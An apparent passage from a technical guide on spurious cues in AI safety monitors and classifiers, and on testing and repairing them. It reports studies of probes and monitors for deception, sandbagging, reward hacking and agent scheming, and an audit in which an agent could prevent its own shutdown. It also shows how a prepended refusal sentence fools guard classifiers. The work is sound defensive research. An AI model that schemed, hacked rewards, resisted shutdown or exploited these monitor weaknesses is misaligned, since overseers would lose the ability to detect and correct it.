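| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

For sandbagging, the result was close to chance. Machine authorship can't explain the difference, because language models produced the outputs in both columns. The clue was text from the staging, such as a system prompt asking for the behaviour.

If a model writes in its reasoning that it will answer wrongly on purpose, a monitor should use that statement, but it shouldn't rely on a system prompt that orders the wrong answer, because that prompt exists only in the test. The range of 8 to 38 points covers both kinds of text, so it doesn't measure reliance on staging alone. Training a model to misbehave may also change its activations in ways that make a probe less accurate, which could explain part of the drop on the specially trained models.

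Builders routinely remove the instruction to misbehave before they test monitors that read outputs. This is harder for a probe, because the model's activations on later words depend on the system prompt even if the probe skips it. It is therefore safest to test the probe when the model has never received the instruction. Another useful check is to use the same words in harmless and malicious prompts. *The Illusion of Intent* reports further weaknesses in probes for malicious intent under this condition.

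### Deception probes whose label is an instruction

In one common way of training deception probes, the instruction is the only difference between the two classes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Put it in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
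3. Record the activations while the model processes the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't see whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train the probe to predict which instruction came first.

The text of the statement is identical in both cases, so its style and length can't help the probe. But the probe learns only what activations look like after an instruction to be deceptive, and its builder hopes they look similar when a model deceives for its own reasons.

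Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes with different settings and calculated how much of the variation in their AUROC each setting explained:

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer of the model | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

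These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. They compared dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers of Gemma, so the choice of instructions could make more difference. Still, the wording a builder uses to stage deception clearly has a large effect on what the probe can detect.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, and that different instructions evoke different kinds of intent. Some of their results support this. Probes trained on control pairs about non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking and role-play, formed a separate group from the deception probes. They would not have done so if the probes detected only that an instruction was unusual. For 12 of 16 types of deception, a probe trained on instructions for the same type also did better than the standard probe on newly generated examples, but the researchers had prompted the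 model to deceive in those examples too.

The standard probe's AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. On that part, the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the system prompt included a request to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving out information. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

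A probe that responds to instructions would make both errors, since requests for fiction and requests to defend a company both call for something other than the plain truth. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same probe scored 0.842 on another part of MASK. An instruction pair about lying under pressure raised the score on the difficult part from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers found the best pair for each dataset by looking at the results, and a builder can do that only with labelled examples of the kind of deception the probe is meant to detect.

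### A monitor trained on another model's writing

Staged, off-policy text doesn't always produce a bad monitor. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a monitor from text written by a different model, before the model it would watch had started to misbehave.

They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. In their coding environment, a flawed test program could accept wrong solutions. The instructions described three ways to exploit it and told the model not to use them. GPT-OSS-20B, the base model, almost always obeyed, with five confirmed violations in 1,995 responses. After further training that rewarded passing the tests, an updated version produced 970 responses with signs of an exploit, though nobody had asked it to cheat.

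Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training texts, each consisting of reasoning followed by an answer:

| What the text shows | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| Using an exploit | 534 |
| Considering an exploit, then solving the problem honestly | 247 |
| Solving the problem honestly without mentioning exploits | 254 |

Each part of this design removes a clue. Claude wrote every text, so Claude's style can't separate cheating from honesty. Both kinds of text used the same pool of coding problems and the same instructions, so those can't either. The texts that consider and reject an exploit are particularly important because, without them, any mention of an exploit would have been a sure sign of cheating. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also varied which exploit appeared, when it first came up and how long the deliberation lasted, so that a fixed plot wouldn't reveal which texts involved cheating.

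The researchers then ran the texts through the base model and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. The monitor compresses the activations up to the current point in the text into 128 numbers, one of which is a score for cheating. The labels applied to individual passages, so the monitor had to learn both whether a text contained cheating and where.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the monitor, without retraining it, on 553 responses by the updated model. Its AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995. When they flagged every response with at least 20 high-scoring tokens, they caught all the responses labelled as cheating, with 14 false alarms. In ten of those 14, a language model that labelled the passages had also found reasoning related to an exploit, although the final answer hadn't triggered the rules for cheating.

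#### Separating the text from the model

The monitor had to cope with two changes at once. It had trained on Claude's writing but had to judge GPT-OSS's, and it had trained on the base model's activations but had to read the updated model's. To separate these changes, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a monitor on every combination:

| | Activations from the base model | Activations from the updated model |
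|---|---|---|
| Text by Claude | The monitor described above | Tests only the change of text |
| Text by the updated model | Tests only the change of model | No change |

All four monitors caught every cheating response, with similar numbers of false alarms, so training on the updated model's own (on-policy) text gave little or no advantage in this case. If the first monitor had depended on Claude's style, the monitors trained on on-policy text should have done clearly better.

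The comparison covers one modest update to one model, with a single random seed, and the training sets differed in size. It can't show small differences in detection, because all four monitors caught everything. The task may have been easy enough for weaker training data to work.

#### What the result leaves open

Length remained a clue in the training texts. Those that used an exploit had a median of 805 words, compared with about 1,080 for the honest ones, even though Ustaomeroglu and Qu had requested shorter honest texts to compensate for Claude's tendency to overrun. They acknowledge that a monitor could use this difference to classify whole responses. It is less likely to explain the result for individual tokens, because the monitor scores each token without information about the response's final length. A builder could check by comparing cheating and honest responses of similar length,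 as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did with the length of agents' commands.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also excluded some of the hardest passages, those in which the model only considered an exploit, so the score of 0.995 mostly reflects how well the monitor separates cheating from ordinary problem-solving. Talk of exploits still seems to have influenced the monitor somewhat, since in several of the false alarms the model raised an exploit and then rejected it.

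The preparation wasn't completely independent of the updated model either. The researchers who wrote Claude's instructions had already read some of that model's responses, and the training texts covered the same three exploits the model later used. Someone preparing for unknown misbehaviour would have neither advantage.

### From imaginary records to working software

Storf and colleagues tested whether monitors of agents could make a similar transition. Preparing each monitor mostly meant choosing a language model and a prompt, which they did using 2,000 synthetic trajectories, half scheming and half honest.

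Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 of these trajectories in full, including the results of the agent's commands. Claude Sonnet 4 judged how realistic each trajectory looked, and Gemini revised it in response. For the other 1,000, one language model acted as the agent and another made up the results of its commands. The test set was 7,500 trajectories in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran real code in isolated computer environments.

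A monitor that flags many honest agents would overwhelm its human reviewers, so Storf and colleagues measured AUROC only where the false-positive rate was below 20%. They scaled this partial AUROC so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. They used each of two synthetic sets to choose the best from three models and 15 prompts, and the two choices scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the test set.

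For comparison, a monitor chosen and refined using 1,000 trajectories from the same environments as the test set scored 0.81, so more realistic examples gave no advantage. The search for this monitor was more limited, but the result suggests that unrealistic training data wasn't the main limit on the monitors' performance.

Choosing among 45 combinations gives a monitor little opportunity to learn the peculiarities of synthetic data. When Storf and colleagues refined the best prompts, performance on the test set usually stayed the same or got worse, and they saw signs that the refined prompts were exploiting quirks of the synthetic examples. One set of prompts, which people had refined using the trajectories written by Gemini alone, did improve. Fine-tuning an open model on all 2,000 trajectories brought no significant gain over choosing a good prompt.

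These results show that monitors can transfer from imaginary software to real software. They don't show that monitors can transfer from staged to unprompted scheming, because only the scheming agents in the test set had received a secret task:

| | Agent carries out a harmful task | Agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent received a secret task | In the test set | Left out |
| Agent received no secret task | Hardly ever happens | In the test set |

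A monitor that detected only the effects of having a secret task would do well on this test. Storf and colleagues left out about 49% of the runs with a secret task because automatic checks didn't confirm that the agent had completed it. A builder could search such runs for those in which the agent ignored the task. If a monitor scored these agents as more suspicious than agents without a secret task, it would be responding to the instruction.

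Runs in which the agent tried to misbehave and failed belong with the harmful ones. Labelling them as harmless can seriously impair a monitor's ability to detect attempts. Jiang and colleagues trained monitors to recognise only successful shortcuts, and on problems with editable tests, the AUROC of these monitors for attempted shortcuts was between 0.13 and 0.65.

### Taking the instruction away

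Jiang and colleagues' data comes closer to filling all four cells. They generated 173,561 trajectories with prompts that invited Qwen3-8B to take shortcuts, but the model still behaved honestly in most of them. A language model labelled some trajectories by what the agent had done, and simple rules labelled the rest. Qwen3-8B produced both the honest and the dishonest trajectories from the same kinds of prompt, so neither the author nor the kind of prompt could reveal the label.

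They then removed the wording that invited shortcuts and ran six detectors on new trajectories without retraining them. They kept the cutoffs that had flagged 1% of honest runs in the original test:

| | Tests the agent can't edit | Tests the agent can edit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with shortcuts, original prompt | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Runs with shortcuts, changed prompt | 0.9% | 19.5% |
| Shortcuts caught, changed prompt | 70–87% | 76–96% |
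| Honest runs flagged, changed prompt | 0.1–0.4% | 1.5–3.0% |

The detectors mostly kept working, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for the tests that the agent couldn't edit. If the detectors had depended on the invitation, they should have missed most of these shortcuts. But this group had only 37 shortcuts, so a detection rate of 70% could be off by about 15 points in either direction.

The results for editable tests are more precise because they rest on 593 shortcuts, but the change of prompt was smaller. The researchers removed only the phrase "by any means necessary", and passing the tests was still the agent's only stated goal. The shortcut rate hardly changed, so builders can sometimes get misbehaviour without asking for it, by using an environment that makes it easy.

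Detection weakened more when the environment changed. On a different coding benchmark with opportunities to cheat, one detector had an AUROC of 0.917 and another only 0.634. The second had done slightly better in the original environment (0.987 against 0.982), which is why the researchers had chosen it as their main detector. Detection also weakened for kinds of cheating that were missing from the training data. When that data contained no tampering with tests, the AUROC for tampering was between 0.76 and 0.82.

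### Measuring how realistic a test is

If the environment matters this much, a builder needs to know how closely a staged test resembles real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) describe a measure they developed at Anthropic for audits, in which one AI model sets up a situation to see whether another will misbehave. An AI judge reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more likely to be the test. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge mistakes the audit for real use. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

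Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits for reward hacking and compared each with 25 transcripts of real programming work. The audits' average win rate was 4.6%, so the judge recognised the audit in almost every comparison. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditing model could use real system prompts, tool definitions and software projects instead of inventing its own.

When explaining how it had recognised the audits, the judge often described them as "too clean", and it also mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure. These remarks became less common when the auditing model used real materials, but the judge pointed out slightly more inconsistencies in the results of the agent's commands, perhaps because the auditing model had more details to keep consistent.

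Better materials helped less when the situation was implausible. In one audit, an agent learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero when the researchers used real materials alone, rose to 15.0% when they only rewrote the scenario, and reached 19.3% when they combined the two changes.

A transcript can get a low win rate because its content is harmful, even if it doesn't look fake. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to label the harmful ones as tests. This is the reverse of the error a monitor makes when it uses staging as a sign of harm. Comparing staged misbehaviour with ordinary real work therefore exaggerates how artificial the staging looks. Staged honest runs give a fairer comparison, and on three tasks of this kind, using real materials consistently improved the win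 rate.

The choice of real transcripts also matters. In a variant where the judge had to find one audit among many real conversations, it sometimes noted that the audit was much longer. Most of the real conversations in that sample happened to be short, so the researchers suspected that the judge was picking the odd one out.

The win rate measures how realistic audits are, not how well monitors work. A builder could apply the same method to a monitor's test set, but a high win rate would show only that one judge had trouble recognising the staging. A monitor trained on thousands of staged examples could still detect clues that the judge missed.

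Probes for "evaluation awareness", meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, aren't a dependable way to check whether a test is realistic. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and fail on freely written prompts. A builder who used one might mainly learn whether the test looked like a benchmark.

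### What companies report about their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic use monitors to review the work of AI agents inside their own companies. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what the two companies have published about how well these monitors work. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might cause. GovAI points out that the results are informative only if these transcripts resemble real attacks.

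At the time of GovAI's analysis, the published figures also covered only part of the monitoring process. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees noticed only obvious cases, this would be little evidence that the monitor catches subtler ones.

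Suppose a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, later filters pass on 60% of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see. Only 43% of the attacks then lead to a response, but a company could truthfully publish the 90% figure. GovAI recommends reporting the share of attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, how much of the agents' work the monitors cover, and how long detection takes.

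Even the 43% applies only to synthetic attacks. If the monitor partly relies on clues that come from staging, the figure for real attacks will be lower, and fuller reporting won't show by how much. GovAI therefore also asks companies to make their synthetic attacks similar to those a misaligned model might really carry out. Companies can compare the setting, length and style of staged transcripts with those of real work, but they have very few real attacks to compare the staged misbehaviour with.

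## Confirming the cue and repairing the classifier

A crossed test set can show that a classifier's errors depend on origin, but not which features of the text cause them. The builder needs to know this before trying a repair, because deleting stock openings from the training data won't help a classifier that relies on length. The most direct check is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of a text and leaves its harmfulness unchanged. If the classifier's verdict changes, it was probably using that feature.

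### Editing the cue

Suppose a builder suspects that a classifier treats a chatbot's stock opening as a sign of harm. The builder can add the opening to 500 harmless texts and count how many verdicts change to "harmful". The builder can also remove the opening from harmful texts and count how many verdicts change to "harmless".

Almost any edit will change a few verdicts, so the builder also needs a control, such as a neutral sentence of the same length. If the opening changes 60 of the 500 verdicts and the neutral sentence changes 10, the opening itself accounts for about 50 changes, or 10% of the verdicts.

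A feature such as formality is harder to edit, because a language model has to rewrite the whole text and will change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. The language model might make a formal text informal, then make the result formal again. *RATE* then compares the two rewrites with each other, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do in their test of reward models.

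### Finding and confirming cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for cues and the edits. Their main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This isn't a safety task, but earlier research had already identified shortcuts in MNLI that the method should find. It works as follows:

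1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a test for negation in the second sentence.
2. Language models check and repair the code, and a program merges duplicates. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. The program runs every test on the data and keeps patterns that predict a label, provided they also do so on examples held back for checking. The ten best go forward.
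4. For each pattern, the program looks at examples that contain it but have a different label from the one it predicts. A classifier that relies on the pattern will make more errors in its favour there.
5. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern. The code confirms the removal, and a different language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed.
6. The pattern counts as a cue the classifier uses if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

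Nine of the ten patterns passed the test for BERT and six passed for RoBERTa, two older language models trained on the same data. Three patterns that influenced BERT had no clear effect on RoBERTa, so a builder has to repeat the test for each classifier. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label failed for both models, but the test had only 27 edited examples of it and could easily have missed a real effect.

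On film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns passed. Words such as "excellent" predicted a positive label, but BERT's classification hardly changed when an edit removed them but kept the opinion.

The task in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, is closer to that of a safety classifier. All ten patterns passed. Removing mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points, although some edits removed several patterns at once, which may exaggerate the effect of each. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, 67 points. Insults are real evidence of toxicity, so showing that a classifier uses a cue isn't enough to determine whether it should.

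A reviewer checked 100 of the edits and judged that 94 had preserved the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If one edit in ten changes the correct label, as in the MNLI sample, even a perfect classifier's probability could fall by up to 10 points on average. Some of the smaller effects on MNLI, around 7 points, could therefore come partly from faulty edits.

The main limitation for a builder worried about origin is that each cue must be expressible in a line of code. The method could find a stock opening or a difference in length, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't find biases of style or topic. A full run cost about $10, so it's still a cheap way to check for the simpler cues.

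### Refusals as a sign of safety

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied safety classifiers that judge a chatbot's answers. Developers often get the harmless answers in their training data from models trained to refuse harmful requests, and the harmful answers from models without that training. The wording of a refusal then reveals which kind of model wrote the answer. Two widely used training sets contain these answers to harmful prompts:

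| | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |

An answer can contain a refusal and still give dangerous instructions, but a classifier trained on this data sees almost no examples of that. To test whether classifiers had learned to treat refusals as safe, Feng and colleagues added a sentence of refusal to the start of 282 harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences, and three unrelated ones as controls. The table gives the share of harmful answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless:

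| Classifier | Training data | Refusal added | Control added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages understate the problem for WildGuard, which caught only 67.4% of the answers before the change. The refusals reversed 56% of its correct detections.

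This is strong evidence that refusals influence the verdict, because the harmful content stayed the same and the controls had little effect. The effect of the added words on WildGuard also grew as they expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment that expressed no refusal changed no verdicts.

The evidence that the training data caused the problem is weaker because the classifiers also differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with that explanation. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explained the danger or offered an alternative instead of just refusing. Refusals also changed between 6% and 18% of verdicts for four classifiers from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, whose developers haven't disclosed the mix of their training data.

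Cues can cause false alarms in the same way. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained to resist prompt attacks reject harmless text more often when it contains words common in attack data, comes late in a prompt, or concerns an unfamiliar topic. A builder should therefore edit both harmful and harmless texts.

### Switching off the components behind a shortcut

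Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the classifiers without retraining them. They looked for the internal components responsible for the shortcut, choosing among attention heads, which move information between words, and individual neurons. For most of the classifiers, the method was:

1. Collect up to 300 cases in which a refusal changes a correct verdict, along with 150 ordinary answers.
2. Give each component a switch that assigns it to one of two groups.
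3. Adjust the switches until the network reproduces the mistaken verdicts with one group active and its normal verdicts on ordinary answers with the other. A penalty keeps the first group small.
4. Permanently turn off the group that produces the mistakes.

The repair removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. On average, a refusal changed 16.4% of verdicts before the repair and 3.4% after it, a relative reduction of 79%. Control sentences had changed 4.2% of verdicts on average before the repair, so the remaining 3.4% may be mostly ordinary instability. The repair also worked when the refusal appeared later in the answer and on two other datasets. It worked least well for GuardReasoner-1B, where a refusal still changed 11.7% of verdicts.

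Average F1 on unedited answers barely changed after the repair, going from 75.3% to 75.0%. The smaller Llama Guard 3 model, however, caught 77.3% of harmful answers, up from 64.2%, while its F1 fell slightly. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 168 of the 1,406 harmless answers, compared with 79 before. Part of its apparent improvement therefore came from flagging more answers whether or not they were harmful.

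Feng and colleagues also tested the repaired classifiers with the same three refusals they had used to find the components, so the results don't show how well the repair works for other refusals. This kind of repair makes most sense for a builder who has a classifier's weights but can't retrain it. The builder must also know the cue in advance.

### Filling the empty cells

A builder who can retrain the classifier should usually start by adding the missing combinations of origin and harm. For the refusal shortcut, these are answers that refuse and then give harmful information. A small number may not be enough. GR-Train has 114 such examples, 0.6% of its refusals, and the classifiers trained on it still had the shortcut.

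The same people or models should write both the harmful and the harmless examples, as Claude did for the training data of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give an early example of matched data in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes OpenAI's moderation system. Their classifier had learned to treat some mentions of demographic groups as hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a blanket, which made it harmless. The classifier then could not predict the label from the template or the insult alone.

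Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the classifier's area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure is higher when a classifier can catch more harmful texts with fewer false alarms.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, generated matched examples by changing the words that determine the label. In their book review data, "free" had become a sign of a negative review, as in a complaint about a boring free book. They replaced "boring" with "interesting" and reversed the label, so that "free" appeared in both kinds of review. Training on the original and altered reviews raised accuracy by 12 to 25 percentage points on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning. Few harmful requests can be made harmless by replacing one word with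 its antonym, so a builder of a safety classifier will usually need a person or a language model to write the matched example.

Filling the cells fails if the new labels are wrong. Markov and colleagues also generated a synthetic set twice the size of their labelled data and labelled each text by what they had asked the language model to write. Adding this set made the classifier worse. They already had plenty of good data, so unchecked examples might do less damage in a project that has less.

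The new examples can also create another imbalance. Retraining made Su and colleagues' fake-news detectors much better at recognising real news written by machines, but in the follow-up study the detectors wrongly flagged more real news written by people.

### Reweighting the examples

If every cell contains some texts, the builder can give more weight to those in the small cells. The weight that makes origin and harm statistically independent is:

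w = P(harm) × P(origin) / P(harm, origin)

Here P(harm) is the share of texts with a given harm label, P(origin) is the share with a given origin, and P(harm, origin) is the share with both. In the training set of 10,000 texts, half are harmful and half are machine-written, so the numerator is always 0.25:

| | Number of texts | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, machine-written | 4,500 | 0.56 | 2,500 |
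| Harmful, human-written | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Harmless, machine-written | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Harmless, human-written | 4,500 | 0.56 | 2,500 |

After weighting, the rule "machine-written means harmful" is only 50% accurate on the training data, so learning it no longer helps. But the classifier now depends heavily on 1,000 texts. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 10,000 to 3,600. That is still better than cutting every cell to 500 texts, which would leave 2,000.

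Reweighting can't fix an empty cell, because the denominator is zero and there are no examples to weight. A very small cell is nearly as bad, because the classifier may memorise its few texts or learn their peculiarities. In this example, a mislabelled text in a small cell also counts nine times as much as one in a large cell.

Experiments with weighting and balancing have had mixed results. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of BERT, using equal numbers of CivilComments examples with and without each confirmed cue. They measured accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. The lowest of these 16 figures rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On MNLI, however, the same approach was no better than ordinary training. They also combined weights like those above with another method, but the weights made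 little difference on either dataset. Fomin's reweighting of prompt-attack datasets didn't help, partly because many of those datasets had empty cells.

### Training against a source classifier

Another approach tries to remove origin from the classifier's internal representation of a text. Training involves three parts: an encoder E that produces the representation, a harm classifier H that reads it, and a source classifier S that tries to identify the text's origin from it. The objective is:

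min over E and H of [ L_harm(E, H) − λ × min over S of L_source(E, S) ]

L_harm and L_source are the errors of the classifiers H and S, respectively. S learns to identify the origin as accurately as it can, while E learns to lower H's error and raise S's. The weight λ sets how much hiding the origin counts relative to detecting harm.

Markov and colleagues used a variant of this for OpenAI's moderation system in 2022. Their classifier did badly on real traffic because much of its training data came from public datasets of shorter texts, often taken from Wikipedia or Twitter. It had learned to treat the "#" symbol as a sign of hate, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets. Instead of a source classifier, they trained a critic to score texts so that the average score for public datasets was as far as possible from the average for OpenAI's traffic. The encoder learned to bring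 the two averages together. This method requires examples of real traffic, but they don't need harm labels.

They compared training with and without the critic at three stages of the project, using the area under the precision–recall curve:

| Category | Public data only | With synthetic data added | With labelled traffic also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
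| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 → 0.529 | 0.532 → 0.531 | 0.640 → 0.633 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |

The critic helped in every category when the builders had only public data. At both later stages, it made hate detection worse. In most categories, labelled traffic helped far more than the critic did.

Hiding origin can also remove evidence of harm. Suppose a classifier trained on the 10,000 texts flags a share t of harmful texts and a share f of harmless ones, regardless of origin. It then flags 0.9t + 0.1f of the machine-written texts and 0.1t + 0.9f of the human-written ones. For its verdicts to be independent of origin, these rates must be equal, which requires t = f. The classifier would then flag harmful and harmless texts equally often, making it useless.

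The builder can avoid this by balancing the data first, or by training separate source classifiers on the harmful and harmless texts. The encoder then has to hide only the differences in source between texts with the same label. This again requires texts for every combination of source and label.

Deleting a cue from the representation carries a similar risk. Ravuru and Srivastava tried LEACE, a method that erases the directions in a network's activations that correspond to chosen features. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 percentage points. When they applied it to sentiment words in film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, even though edits had shown that BERT didn't depend on those words.

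### Rewriting every text with one model

A builder can also have one language model rewrite all the training texts, harmful and harmless, so that they share its style. This is attractive when the texts come from many sources and the builder can't replace them, but it removes only some of the signs of where each text came from.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to identify which of eight language models had written an answer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time:

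| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 81.4% |
| A third of the sentences paraphrased by a language model | 77.9% |
| Everything paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Everything paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, capitals, punctuation and some words at each end | 55.9% |

Paraphrasing keeps many of a writer's choices about what to include and in what order. Sun and colleagues could still identify which model had written the answers, with accuracy well above chance, after another model had summarised them. Some of the differences they describe may survive rewriting. For example, ChatGPT tended to explain things in detail, while Claude was more direct.

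Rewriting can also make the labels wrong, as it can in a crossed test set. If the language model softens only the harmful texts, its cautious phrases become a new cue. Comparing the texts before and after rewriting, or training a word-count model on the rewritten set, can reveal this.

In deployment, the classifier will also receive text that nobody has rewritten. The builder can rewrite that text too, but this adds cost and delay, and the rewrite may remove the evidence of harm. Rewriting some of the texts from every cell and keeping the originals is usually safer than rewriting everything.

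### Widening the training data

A builder can train on more sources instead of trying to hide the differences between them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included ordinary user traffic, attack requests that experts had selected and labelled, and harmless questions about security that resembled attacks. It also included synthetic conversations that became malicious over several turns, and similar ones that stayed harmless. Because synthetic conversations appeared under both labels, the probes couldn't identify an attack just by detecting that a conversation was synthetic.

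Four kinds of text appeared only in the final test, including prompts close to a million tokens long. Three of the probes had these results:

| | Attention probe, short prompts only | Attention probe, long prompts added | Redesigned probe, short prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
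| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a million harmless tokens can dilute the signal from a short attack. Training on long prompts mostly fixed this, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. It did nearly as well on long prompts without being trained on them, so changing the classifier's design can sometimes replace extra data.

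Neither repair solved the other problems. Both probes still missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though their training data had included such attacks. They also missed more than a third of the attacks rewritten as stories. The work informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues found that no method was best on every kind of text.

Adding data from more sources works best when the builder knows what kinds of text the classifier will encounter. It can make the classifier rely more on origin if the new sources supply only one label. For example, adding long attacks without long harmless prompts would teach the classifier that length is a sign of harm.

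### Checking that the repair worked

A repaired classifier should be tested on text that wasn't used in the repair. If the builder filled the empty cells with GPT-4o's writing, the model-written texts in the final crossed test set should come from other language models, and the human-written texts from new sources. Otherwise the classifier may have learned only that GPT-4o's writing can be harmless. The builder should also repeat the counterfactual edits with new versions of the cue, since the classifier may have learned to ignore only particular sentences.

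The final test needs data that wasn't used to choose the cutoff or the best version of the repair. Kramár and colleagues chose cutoffs on traffic unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on coding requests. To make sure rewriting hadn't turned their test attacks into harmless prompts, they had a language model check that Gemini's answers to them were harmful.

It helps to set the pass mark in advance and apply it to the whole confidence interval. If the builder will accept a false-positive gap of 5 percentage points, a measured gap of 3 points with a margin of error of 4 isn't good enough, because the true gap could be 7. The classifier should also meet fixed limits for false positives and missed harm in each cell, at the cutoff it will use in deployment.

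Some results suggest that the repair has only moved the fault:

| Result after the repair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap by origin has changed sign | The new training data links harm to the opposite origin |
| Edits change fewer verdicts, but more harmless texts are flagged | The classifier has become stricter about everything |
| Edits change almost no verdicts, and few harmful texts are caught | There are hardly any correct detections left to reverse |
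| The gap has closed for one generator but not for others | The classifier has learned an exception for that generator's style |
| The old cue has lost its effect, but another has gained influence | The classifier has switched shortcuts |

Feng and colleagues saw the third of these results when they switched off only neurons in WildGuard. Refusals at the start of an answer no longer changed any verdicts, but the classifier caught just 30% of harmful answers, down from 67%. Testing only the edits would have made the repair look perfect.

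A switch to another shortcut is harder to notice because the builder may not be testing for it. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a review, cites research in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. After a repair, the builder should repeat the edits for every cue that the original audit found, including those the classifier had ignored.
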